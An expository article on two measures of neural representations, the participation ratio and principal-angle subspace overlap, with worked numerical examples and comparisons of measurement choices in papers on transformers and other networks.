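# Participation Ratio and Principal-Angle Overlap as Measures of How Neural Representations Change in Training and Fine-Tuning

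## What is measured when a representation changes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The pattern these activations form over many inputs is a representation. Training changes this pattern, and the participation ratio (PR) and principal-angle overlap are two ways to quantify the change. PR is a soft count of the directions over which the activations spread. Principal-angle overlap measures how far two sets of directions coincide. Neither measure responds to every kind of change in the activations, so it helps to know first which kinds are possible.

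Most networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. The layers run in order, each computing an update from the vectors and adding it to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained a typical small transformer with 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Each of its layers adds to the stream twice, once from an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and once from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

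In pretraining, developers fit the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, by having it predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains those weights further on a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as questions with good answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

### From activations to a covariance spectrum

An activation matrix records the activations at one layer of one checkpoint for a set of inputs, with a row for each input (or token) and a column for each neuron or coordinate. Running 1,000 tokens through Oskin's model gives a 1,000 by 768 matrix at each layer. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) treats such a matrix as a sample from a much larger one. In a brain recording, both the stimuli (rows) and the neurons (columns) are samples. In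 a language model, the researcher usually has every column, but the rows are still a small selection from all the text the model could read.

Suppose there are four inputs and two neurons, and the rows are (12, 6), (8, 2), (11, 3) and (9, 5). The column means are 10 and 4. Subtracting them centres the data, giving (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each neuron has a variance of 2.5, and the covariance between the two, the average product of their centred values, is 1.5. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariance in the other two entries.

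The four centred points form a cross tilted at 45 degrees. Its long arm runs along the direction (1, 1) with a variance of 4, and its short arm runs along (1, −1) with a variance of 1. These directions are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and next most. Their variances, 4 and 1, are the covariance spectrum. PR is the squared sum of the spectrum divided by the sum of its squares. Here it is 25/17, or about 1.47, so the points effectively use more than one direction but fewer than two.

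Centring matters a good deal because without it the result mostly reflects the mean. The uncentred PR of the same four points is 1.02, and the leading direction lies within about half a degree of the mean vector (10, 4). Chun and colleagues use separate symbols for the centred and uncentred quantities and study the centred one. They also distinguish centring each column across inputs, as above, from centring each row across neurons, which generally gives a different dimensionality.

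### Four kinds of change

Training can shift the mean of these activations, increase or decrease their overall scale, move variance from some directions to others, or rotate the directions. The table shows the effect of each change when applied separately to the four points. Its last column gives the squared cosine of the angle between the leading directions before and after the change.

| Change | Mean | Total variance | Spectrum | PR | Overlap of leading directions |
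|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 4) | 5 | 4, 1 | 1.47 | 1 |
| Add (5, −3) to every row | (15, 1) | 5 | 4, 1 | 1.47 | 1 |
| Double every activation | (20, 8) | 20 | 16, 4 | 1.47 | 1 |
| Redistribute variance | (10, 4) | 5 | 3, 2 | 1.92 | 1 |
| Turn by 45° about the mean | (10, 4) | 5 | 4, 1 | 1.47 | 0.5 |

Of the changes in the table, PR responds only to a redistribution of variance, while the overlap responds to a rotation of the subspace. Neither measure detects a shift in the mean or a change of scale, so detecting those requires also reporting the distance between the means and the total variance.

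The result for the mean holds for any activation matrix, and the proof is one line. Add a constant vector c to every row x. The mean m becomes m + c, and the centred row is (x + c) − (m + c) = x − m, which is what it was before. The centred matrix is identical entry by entry, so everything computed from it is identical too. This has practical consequences. Researchers sometimes add a fixed "steering vector" to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The intervention may change what the model writes, yet at the layer where they add the vector, centred PR and the overlap of centred subspaces cannot move. (Later layers are nonlinear, so there they may.)

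If an offset c is added to the activations for only half of the inputs, and which half is independent of the rest of the activation, it increases the variance along c by a quarter of c's squared length. Whether c affects the measured variance therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

The clean separation in the table also depends on keeping only one leading direction. If the two variances swap, so that the variance is 4 along (1, −1) and 1 along (1, 1), PR is still 1.47, but the overlap of leading directions drops to 0 even though neither axis has moved. If the comparison kept both directions, each subspace would be the whole plane and the overlap would always be 1. The two covariance matrices are the same whether the variances swapped or the whole cloud rotated by 90 degrees, so distinguishing these cases requires tracking individual inputs from one activation matrix to the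 other.

### What goes into the formula

Papers apply these formulas to several kinds of table, and a PR of 20 for one kind is barely comparable to a PR of 20 for another.

Researchers most often measure activations, which show how many directions the model's internal states spread over on a particular set of inputs. To measure the change itself, they run the same inputs through the base model and the fine-tuned one, subtract the activations row by row, and compute the spectrum of the differences. The change can occupy two or three directions even when each model's activations occupy dozens. Centring the differences removes any shift shared by all rows, so if fine-tuning has only added the same vector to every row, the centred differences are all zero.

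The singular values of a weight matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain special directions, are computed without any inputs. They describe what a layer would do to any vector, including vectors that never occur in practice. A weight update, the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, shows what training changed in the weights. The simplest update has rank one and is the product of a column u and a row v. For an unchanged input x, it changes the layer's output by the number v·x times u, so the output always moves along u. If v·x is nearly the same for every input, the update does little more than shift the mean, but if v·x varies, the variance along u changes as well. The same kind of weight update can therefore change centred PR or leave it unchanged, depending on the data.

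Gradients describe which small change to the weights or activations would raise or lower the training loss fastest at the current point, so gradients at a finished checkpoint are weak evidence about the effects of large changes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used gradients to predict what would happen to fully trained models when he replaced a component's activation with its average. The correlation between prediction and measurement ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five tiny transformers and was negative in three of them. In a larger model, with 70 million parameters, the correlation was 0.05, but summing gradients along the whole path from the average to the actual activation raised it to 0.98.

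Even a single paper can report PR for different kinds of objects. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, report it for a network's last hidden layer and also for a regression matrix that maps their task's inputs to its targets, which is a property of the data and not of any trained network. For the matrix, they use singular values in the formula. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix correspond to squared singular values, so the two versions give different results for the same spectrum. For example, variances of 4 and 1 give a PR of 1.47, while their square roots, 2 and 1, give 1.8. Comparing PRs across papers therefore requires checking whether each was computed from eigenvalues or singular values.

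### Shared and unshared coordinates

Subtracting one model's activations from another's assumes that each column plays the same role in both. There is good reason to assume this for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. The two activation matrices are therefore identical at step zero, and any later difference comes from fine-tuning.

Two models that started from different random weights have no such common point, and the architecture does not supply one. Rotating the whole residual stream leaves the model's outputs unchanged if every weight matrix that writes to it is rotated in the same way and every matrix that reads from it applies the reverse rotation. McCann notes that the gains in the normalisation steps first have to be folded into the neighbouring weights. The resulting versions of the model all make the same predictions,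 so the training data cannot favour one over another.

McCann tested how far apart such models end up, using the tiny transformers and nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on one copy. When he applied it to another copy, it reconstructed the activations worse than always guessing their mean. After he fitted a single rotation between the two copies from one batch of activations, the autoencoder's explained variance was within 0.025 of what it reached on its own model. For a residual stream of width d, a rotation drawn uniformly at random lies at a distance of about √(2d) from no rotation. That distance is 32 for Pythia's width of 512, and the fitted rotations matched it to 0.1%.

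This is a single-author preprint on small models, and one of its results is hard to reconcile with the others. McCann found that dictionary entries from different copies matched well without any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in Pythia. In 512 dimensions, the best match among several thousand random directions would have a cosine of around 0.2. McCann concludes that dictionary similarity is a misleading statistic, but the result is also a reason to replicate the study. Oskin's work offers some independent support. Two of his models, trained from different seeds and aligned by the directions used to read out their predictions, represented concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, as would be expected of unrelated frames.

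A rotation does not alter the covariance spectrum, so researchers can compare the PR of residual streams across unrelated models. Before they can compare subspace overlap, they must align the models' coordinates; otherwise, they need a method that matches inputs instead. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) matches inputs by feeding the same texts to two copies of the language model BERT with different random initialisations, then tests whether a one-to-one mapping connects the resulting spaces. Inside feed-forward blocks, PR can also depend on the choice of coordinates. With the common ReLU activation function, scaling a neuron up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor changes the spectrum without affecting the output.

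Common ancestry also doesn't guarantee that two models share the same coordinates. McCann reports that the rotation account holds between checkpoints of a single training run too, so a model's coordinates can drift during training. Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining, so one would expect less drift, but this needs checking. A reasonable test is to fit a rotation between the base model and its descendant on the same inputs, though the fit gives little information about directions in which the activations hardly vary. A rotation between these two models is a finding about fine-tuning, the fourth kind of change above, while a rotation between unrelated models reflects only their different starting points.

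### Where the two measures come from

Camille Jordan introduced principal angles, the older of the two measures, in 1875. In 1936 Harold Hotelling derived their cosines in statistics as the canonical correlations between two sets of variables. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, gave accurate methods for computing them. The standard method of the time began by multiplying the data matrices together, which could lose considerable precision. Björck and Golub instead built an orthonormal basis for each subspace and computed singular values from those bases.

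The participation ratio comes from physics, where it describes how much of a system takes part in something, such as a vibration. In *Continuum limit of the vibrational properties of amorphous solids* (2017), the ratio is 1 when all N particles vibrate equally and 1/N when only one does. Physicists who study electrons in disordered materials use the inverse to measure how many sites contribute to an electron's wavefunction. Neuroscientists replaced particles with principal components and dropped the division by N, which turns the fraction into a count. *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009) already uses an effective dimension of this kind, which equals n when n components share the variance equally.

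Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, then asked what such a count depends on. They used recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching in eight directions. PR was 7.1 for 109 neurons in one animal and 4.6 for 42 in the other. They proved that PR cannot exceed a quantity they call neural task complexity, roughly the range of conditions the experiment covers divided by how far conditions must change before the activity does. This limit was 10.5 for the first monkey and 8.6 for the second, so the low PR came mostly from an easy task and smooth activity rather than from a simple circuit. Recording more neurons of the same kind would not have raised PR past those limits. With a finite set of stimuli, PR cannot exceed the number of stimuli. Similarly, if a language model is measured on 50 prompts, with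 one row for each, centred PR cannot exceed 49, however wide the model is.

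## Counting dimensions with the participation ratio

With λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the covariance eigenvalues, the formula for the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the eigenvalues are 4, 3, 2 and 1, their sum is 10 and the sum of their squares is 30, so PR is 10²/30, or about 3.33. PR is less than four because the variance is spread unequally across the four directions.

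The rank of the matrix, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, would be exactly 4. But rank is of little use on real activations. According to *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025), many or all of the singular values of a real-world matrix are nonzero, so the rank is usually close to its maximum. PR changes smoothly, which is why Chun and colleagues call it a softer count. Adding a fifth direction of variance 0.01 to four directions of variance 1 raises the rank from 4 to 5, but raises PR only from 4 to 4.02.

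Dividing each eigenvalue by the total variance gives pᵢ, direction i's share of the variance, and PR is 1/Σpᵢ². The sum Σpᵢ² is the probability that two units of variance, drawn at random, come from the same direction. With four equal directions, that probability is 1/4, so PR is 4. Small directions count for little because the shares are squared. A direction with 1% of the variance adds only 0.0001 to the sum.

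### Bounds and invariances

PR always lies between 1 and the rank. The lower bound follows from expanding the numerator into the sum of the squared eigenvalues plus the products of all pairs of different eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are variances, so these products are never negative, and the numerator is at least as large as the denominator. PR equals 1 only when a single eigenvalue is nonzero.

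For the upper bound, suppose that r eigenvalues are nonzero, and that as a set of numbers they have mean m and variance s². Their sum is rm and the sum of their squares is r(m² + s²), which gives

PR = r / (1 + s²/m²)

PR is the rank r reduced according to how uneven the nonzero eigenvalues are, so it cannot exceed r and reaches r only when they are all equal. For eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, the mean is 2.5 and the variance is 1.25, so PR is 4/(1 + 1.25/2.5²) = 4/1.2, which is again about 3.33.

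Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, state the same bounds and write PR in a form that needs no eigenvalues:

PR = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

Here C is the covariance matrix, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because C is symmetric, tr(C²) is the sum of all its squared entries. The four points in the earlier example had a variance of 2.5 along each axis and a covariance of 1.5, so the numerator is 5² = 25 and the denominator is 2.5² + 2.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² = 17, as before.

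The trace form also explains why PR ignores rotation and overall scale, as it did for the four points. Rotating the activations doesn't change the trace of C or C². Multiplying every activation by a number a multiplies every eigenvalue by a², so the numerator and denominator of PR both gain a factor of a⁴, which cancels. Multiplying only one neuron's activations by a generally changes PR, because it doesn't scale all the eigenvalues equally.

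### One number for a whole spectrum

Two representations can have nearly the same PR even when their variance is distributed very differently. If the variance is split equally among four directions, PR is 4. If one direction has half the variance and the other half is spread evenly over a thousand directions, the sum of squared shares is 0.25 for the large direction plus 0.00025 for all the others together, so PR is 3.996.

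If the leading direction has a share p of the variance, Σpᵢ² is at least p², so PR is at most 1/p². If that direction has half the variance, PR can be at most 4, however wide the network is. If it has 90%, PR can be at most 1.23.

Other summaries weight the spectrum differently. The best known in machine learning is the entropy-based effective rank, also called RankMe after *RankMe* (2022), which used it to predict how useful an image model trained without labels would be on later tasks. To calculate it, divide each singular value of the embedding matrix (one embedding vector per input) by their sum, take the entropy −Σp log p of the resulting shares, and raise e to that power. Like PR, it gives n for n equal directions. But singular values are proportional to the square roots of variances, with σᵢ = √(Nλᵢ) for N inputs (*PEIRA*, 2026). Taking the root reduces the relative differences between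 large and small values, so weak directions contribute far more to RankMe than to PR. *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) computes an entropy from squared singular values instead, and the two versions can give results that differ by more than a factor of ten.

Stable rank, by contrast, is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026), which defines it alongside the effective rank, describes it as less sensitive to outlying singular values. This is true for small outliers, but a single large one can almost entirely determine the result.

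A more familiar method is to count the principal components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, often 90%. The table compares all of these methods on three spectra.

| Measure | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Four equal | Half in one, half over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 4 | 1,001 |
| RankMe (singular values) | 3.88 | 4 | 928 |
| Effective rank from variances | 3.60 | 4 | 63 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 3 | 4 | 801 |
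| PR | 3.33 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Stable rank | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |

On the last spectrum, the measures give values from 2 to 1,001, all of them correct. Except for the 90% count, whose position varies, the measures always rank in the order shown in the table, because each gives more weight to the largest directions than the one above it. If PR fell while RankMe held steady, that would mean variance had moved into a few leading directions while the weak ones remained.

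*RankMe* found a correlation of 0.99 between its entropy measure and a rank that counts singular values above a threshold. This is good evidence that the two measures are interchangeable for the image embeddings tested, but not that either is interchangeable with the participation ratio, which gives weak directions almost no weight.

The decay exponent describes the shape of the spectrum rather than counting dimensions. If the nth largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n^α, a plot of the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −α. With α = 2, PR never passes 2.5, however many directions there are. With α = 1, it keeps growing slowly, from 34 for a thousand directions to 58 for ten thousand. The exponent therefore indicates how PR would change in a wider network with the same kind of spectrum, which PR alone cannot show. But the exponent is meaningful only if the plot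 is close to straight, which rules out the spectrum with a spike followed by a thousand equal directions. The fitted value also depends on which part of the spectrum the researcher fits.

### Curved lines and local dimension

The measures so far count linear dimensions, which can outnumber the variables needed to specify a point. Suppose a network represents the time of day as an angle t, using 100 neurons whose activations are cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t. Over a full day, each neuron has a variance of one half and no two are correlated, so all 100 eigenvalues are equal. PR, the rank, RankMe and the stable rank are therefore all 100. But the activations lie on a closed curve, and the time alone determines a point's position on it.

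The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to move around locally on the shape the data form. The usual estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions at the scale of these distances, the ratio μ of the second distance to the first exceeds any x ≥ 1 with probability x^(−d). For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. TwoNN finds the d that best fits the observed ratios.

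For the loop of 100 neurons, TwoNN would give about 1, provided there are enough points that each one's nearest neighbours lie next to it along the loop. A small amount of noise in every neuron can raise the estimate, because it turns the loop into a thin tube, and at distances smaller than the tube's width the data have 100 dimensions. Chun and colleagues name this sensitivity to noise as the main weakness of TwoNN, whose estimates otherwise depend little on sample size.

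Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found that the two kinds of dimension moved in opposite directions in real language models. They measured the residual streams of seven Pythia models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 17-word sentences generated from a fixed template with twelve slots, each filled from its own list of 50 words. Their linear dimension was the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance. When they shuffled the words within each sentence, destroying its meaning but keeping its vocabulary, TwoNN fell and the linear count rose. Across model sizes, TwoNN stayed on the order of ten, while the linear count grew in proportion to the width of the residual stream, by roughly 0.46 components per extra unit of width on the most varied sentences (correlation above 0.99).

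Lee and colleagues interpret this to mean that linear dimension reflects form, or the surface variety of the text, while local dimension reflects meaning, or the structure the model has extracted from the text. The shuffling result fits that interpretation, but shuffled text is also unlike anything in the training data, and that unfamiliarity could compress the representations too.

### The "nonsensical" results for Pythia

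The same paper also computed PR, but its appendix calls the results "nonsensical" because PR was lower than TwoNN. The appendix's explanation is that the directions PR counts hold only 60 to 80% of the variance. Some figure captions say instead that PR was higher than the local dimension. The captions are probably wrong, because that result would not be nonsensical. The paper's 99% count, which is also a linear dimension, is higher than the local one, and the paper treats this as a central finding.

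The rank, a measure of linear dimension, cannot be lower than the local dimension, because a shape with d local dimensions cannot fit into a flat space with fewer than d. PR, also a linear measure, can be lower. For example, suppose points fill a plank, with a variance of 100 along its length and 1 in each of the other two directions. Given enough points, TwoNN gives 3, because the plank is solid. PR gives 102²/10,002, or 1.04, because nearly all of the variance lies along the length.

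Something similar would be enough to explain the Pythia result. If a single direction has a third of the variance, the 1/p² limit keeps PR at or below 9 regardless of the rest of the spectrum, and the TwoNN estimates were around ten. Directions with that much of the variance are common in language models.

The 60 to 80% figure is accurate, but it is a weak objection to PR because PR does not estimate how many directions are needed to hold the data. Chun and colleagues cite 70 to 80% as typical, though the share varies. The leading directions, taken up to the number PR indicates, hold all of the variance when it is split equally among four directions, and just over half when there is one strong direction and a thousand weak ones. Lee and colleagues wanted the smallest flat space that accounts for nearly all of the variance, so they were right to prefer a threshold to PR.

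The threshold has the same weakness in a milder form. The plank needs only two components for 99% of its variance, again fewer than its three local dimensions. Lee and colleagues saw the same problem in Pythia-160m, where fewer than 50 components reached 99% in the middle layers on shuffled text. They traced it to "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates with outsized values, and found that raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced the effect. In that model, the correlation between the linear count and the surface variety of the text, estimated by how well a file of the sentences compresses, was −0.50, compared with 0.86 or more in all but one of the other models. They kept the measure despite this outlier, and a low PR is likewise worth checking against the spectrum before discarding it.

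The threshold also affects how to interpret their result on width, because a count at 99% mostly reflects the small eigenvalues. PR could stay flat as the models grew without contradicting that result.

### Choices that change the number

Two groups can apply the correct formula to the same model and still report very different PRs, because several decisions come before the formula.

The effect of skipping centring, shown for four points in the first section, grows with the size of the mean. Suppose four directions have a variance of 1 each, and the mean is a vector of length 10 at right angles to all of them. The centred PR is 4. Without centring, the mean counts as a fifth direction with a value of 100, and PR drops to 1.08. Even closely related measures differ in whether they centre the data. *Predict and Reconstruct* computes its ranks from centred embeddings, while the formula in *PEIRA*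 has no centring step.

Researchers can also divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, which replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix. For two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 100 and 1, PR is 1.02 from the covariance matrix and 2 from the correlation matrix. For D neurons, the correlation version simplifies to

PR = D / (1 + (D − 1)c)

where c is the average squared correlation between different neurons. This makes it a measure of redundancy. A thousand neurons with an average squared correlation of only 0.01 have a PR of 91. It prevents a few loud neurons from deciding the result, but at a price: neurons that hardly vary count as much as any other, and the result now depends on the coordinate system, since rotating the activations changes which variances the researcher divides by.

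Researchers must also choose which tokens become rows. Lee and colleagues used the last token of each sentence, because only that token can draw on the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues used all of the roughly 253,000 tokens in a standard validation text. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, took the last piece of a chosen word in each sentence. These rows vary for different reasons. The covariance over all tokens is the covariance between the averages of different texts plus the average covariance within a text. The within-text part includes variation due to such things as which word is at each position. Keeping only one averaged vector per text discards that part completely.

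Speech researchers have disagreed about the same step. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) sums each recording's embeddings over time into one vector before computing RankMe. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* hypothesizes that this loses useful information. For language models there is no single right choice, but a PR computed from last tokens and one computed from all tokens should never be plotted on the same axis.

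Dividing PR by the width D expresses the count as a fraction of the available dimensions. This helps if the count grows in proportion to width, as the 99% count did in the Pythia models. If the count doesn't grow, the division creates a misleading trend. A count of 10 is 2% of a width of 512 but 0.2% of a width of 5,120, so a plot of the fractions would make larger models appear to collapse although only the width has changed. Entropy measures are normalised differently, by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the width or of the rank. Four equal directions in a width of 768 score 0.21 when the logarithm of the width is used, but PR divided by width gives 0.005. Reporting both the raw count and the width is safest.

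### Other quantities with the same name

The formula accepts any list of non-negative numbers, and some papers apply it to lists that have nothing to do with eigenvalues.

Wu and colleagues compute an "energy" PR for the activations inside feed-forward blocks. They square each neuron's activations, sum them over all tokens, and put the totals into the formula. These totals are the diagonal of the uncentred covariance matrix, so the calculation ignores how neurons vary together. If 1,000 neurons all carried the same signal, the energy PR would be 1,000 and the PR over eigenvalues would be 1. Leaving out the off-diagonal entries can only shrink the denominator, so the energy PR is never lower than the eigenvalue PR computed from the same uncentred matrix.

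The energy PR also depends on the axes. After centring, the four points from the first section give the two neurons equal energy, so the energy PR is 2. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees changes the energies to 4 and 1, which lowers the energy PR to 1.47. The PR over eigenvalues is 1.47 before and after the rotation.

That dependence can be useful to a researcher. Inside a feed-forward block, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are natural units, and Wu and colleagues wanted to know how many of them contribute. They compared an ordinary transformer of 2 billion parameters with one whose middle layers are narrower. In the ordinary model, the energy PR fell below 5% of the width by about the tenth layer, while the other model kept around 1,000 effective neurons in its middle layers. These results show how evenly energy is spread across neurons, but they give little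 evidence of how many independent directions the activations span, since neurons with equal energy can still be copies of one another.

In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the participation ratio to a single vector instead of a covariance spectrum. Diffusion transformers generate images or sound by removing noise in steps, and a conditional embedding is the vector that specifies what the model should generate. Pham and colleagues put the absolute values of this vector's entries into the formula, so the result describes how many entries are large. For REPA, an image model with 1,152 entries per vector, the result is 17.67, or 1.5% of the width. A vector of independent random values from a normal distribution would reach only about 64%, so 100% is not a realistic reference point.

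Their results for X-MDPT, a model that generates pictures of people in given poses, show how much this quantity can differ from the usual PR. The model's vectors have a magnitude PR of 496 out of 1,024, the highest of the eight models they tested. Yet vectors for different inputs point in almost exactly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9998. Nearly half of the entries count as active, but in much the same way for every input, so centring would remove most of what this PR measures.

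When a paper is unclear about which version it used, you can find out by applying a random rotation to its activations and computing the number again. A PR over covariance eigenvalues will stay the same up to rounding error, while the versions based on coordinates will generally change.

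## Comparing directions with principal angles

PR ignores rotation, so it could stay the same even if fine-tuning replaced all of a network's directions. Principal angles compare the directions by measuring the tilt between two subspaces, which are flat spaces through the origin, such as lines and planes.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. For two activation matrices with the same columns, such as those of a base model and its fine-tuned version, a singular value decomposition finds all of the angles at once:

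1. Choose k, the number of directions to keep from each matrix.
2. Centre each matrix and take its k leading principal components. Write them as the columns of a matrix with d rows, where d is the width of the layer. Call the two results A and B. Their columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others in its matrix.
3. Multiply to get AᵀB, a k by k table of the cosines between the columns of A and the columns of B.
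4. Compute the singular values of AᵀB. These are the cosines of the principal angles, starting with the smallest angle.

Subspace overlap is the mean of the squared cosines. It has a compact form in terms of projectors. The matrix P_A = AAᵀ projects any vector onto the first subspace, discarding whatever lies outside it, and P_B = BBᵀ does the same for the second. A trace doesn't change when the last matrix in a product moves to the front, so

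tr(P_A P_B) = tr(AAᵀBBᵀ) = tr(BᵀAAᵀB) = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + …

The last step holds because BᵀAAᵀB is AᵀB multiplied by its own transpose, and the trace of such a product is the sum of the squared singular values. Dividing by the number of angles, which is the dimension of the smaller subspace, gives

overlap = tr(P_A P_B) / min(k_A, k_B)

For example, one plane in three dimensions might have the axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another the axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87). Their second axes are 60° apart. AᵀB has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°, and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

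The same second plane can also be described by the two diagonals between its axes. The cosines in AᵀB then become 0.71 and 0.71 in the first row and 0.35 and −0.35 in the second. Someone comparing axes one pair at a time would conclude that the planes have no axis in common, but the singular values are still 1 and 0.5.

### Different summaries of the same angles

Published papers reduce the angles to a single score in several ways. For the two planes, the mean squared cosine is 0.625 and the mean cosine is 0.75. The Frobenius norm of AᵀB (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by √k is √1.25/√2, or about 0.79.

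*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Frobenius version to compare a language model's activations during correct and incorrect attempts at the same problems. When the two subspaces have different ranks, it divides by the square root of the smaller rank. The resulting score is the square root of subspace overlap, so a reported 0.5 is an overlap of 0.25. The mean cosine can't be converted to overlap, because sets of angles with the same mean cosine can have different mean squared cosines.

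Other papers report only one of the angles. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the smallest in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. They showed image networks pictures of black and white dots, then found one subspace that tracked the number of dots and another that tracked the proportion of white ones. In all twelve architectures they tested, training on natural images increased the smallest angle between the two subspaces. For AlexNet, an early image network, there was only one angle because the number subspace had one dimension. The other eleven networks had two dimensions for each quantity, so there was a second angle that the score doesn't include. For the two planes above, the smallest angle is 0°, the same as for identical planes.

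The smallest angle is still a reasonable choice for studying interference, since it is the angle between the subspaces' closest directions. Cho and colleagues edited the activations of trained networks to increase or decrease this angle by up to 15°. When the angle was larger, removing the subspace for one quantity damaged a linear readout of the other less, although the readouts were about as accurate as before when nothing was removed.

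A theorem about fine-tuning depends on the largest angle instead. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove a lower bound on the error of a two-layer linear network with good pretrained features when it is tested on unfamiliar data after fine-tuning. The bound grows with the cosine of the largest angle between the pretrained features and the input directions missing from the training data. If even one feature direction lies entirely within the training data, that angle is 90° and the bound is trivial. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle could replace it, which would imply errors in every direction outside the training data rather than only some.

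### Chance level

Two random subspaces have an expected overlap of k/d, which is the chance level. If A is fixed and B is drawn at random, with every orientation equally likely, the expected value of P_B is the same in every direction, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix. P_B always has trace k, so the multiple is k/d. The expected value of tr(P_A P_B) is therefore (k/d) × k, and dividing by k gives k/d.

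In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.004 for 16 directions and 0.25 for 1,024. An overlap of 0.25 would therefore be far above chance for 16 directions but no higher than chance for 1,024. The table also gives approximate chance values for the other summaries.

| Summary | The two planes | Chance, k = 16 | Chance, k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared cosine | 0.625 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
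| Mean cosine | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Frobenius norm / √k | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Cosine of the smallest angle | 1 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Cosine of the largest angle | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |

The smallest principal angle between two unrelated subspaces with 1,024 directions each is about 30°. The two planes have an overlap of 0.625, slightly below the 2/3 expected for random planes. Their shared axis is also unremarkable, because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line.

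Subtracting the chance level from the overlap and dividing by one minus the chance level gives a score of 0 at chance and 1 for identical subspaces. With 1,024 directions, an overlap of 0.5 becomes a score of 0.33. With 16 directions, the correction barely matters, and the overlap between random subspaces has a standard deviation of only about 0.0003. An overlap of 0.01 is therefore far above chance even though the subspaces are almost perpendicular, so a paper should report the size of the overlap as well as its significance.

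The overlap expected by chance also differs between groups of coordinates in the same model. Jha and colleagues found nearly complete overlap between correct and incorrect attempts in the roughly 5% of coordinates with unusually large average activations, and lower overlap in the rest. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model they used for this analysis, 5% is about 77 of 1,536 coordinates. If each subspace had rank 20, the chance value of their score would be about 0.51 in the small group and 0.12 in the large one. Some of the difference could therefore come from group size, and a random baseline for each group would separate that effect from a real difference in overlap.

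### Choosing a random baseline

The k/d formula assumes every direction in the space is equally likely. Real activations occupy a small part of the space, which makes accidental overlap more likely.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Their theory predicts that the network represents each process in its own plane, perpendicular to the other four, for a total of ten dimensions. Tracking every combination of states jointly would take 242. During training, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell to about ten, and they report that the planes were orthogonal. Near-orthogonality would be weak evidence on its own, because two random planes in a residual stream of width 120 have an expected overlap of only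 2/120, or 0.017. But random planes within the ten dimensions in use have an expected overlap of 0.2, so perpendicular planes are much less likely to arise there by chance.

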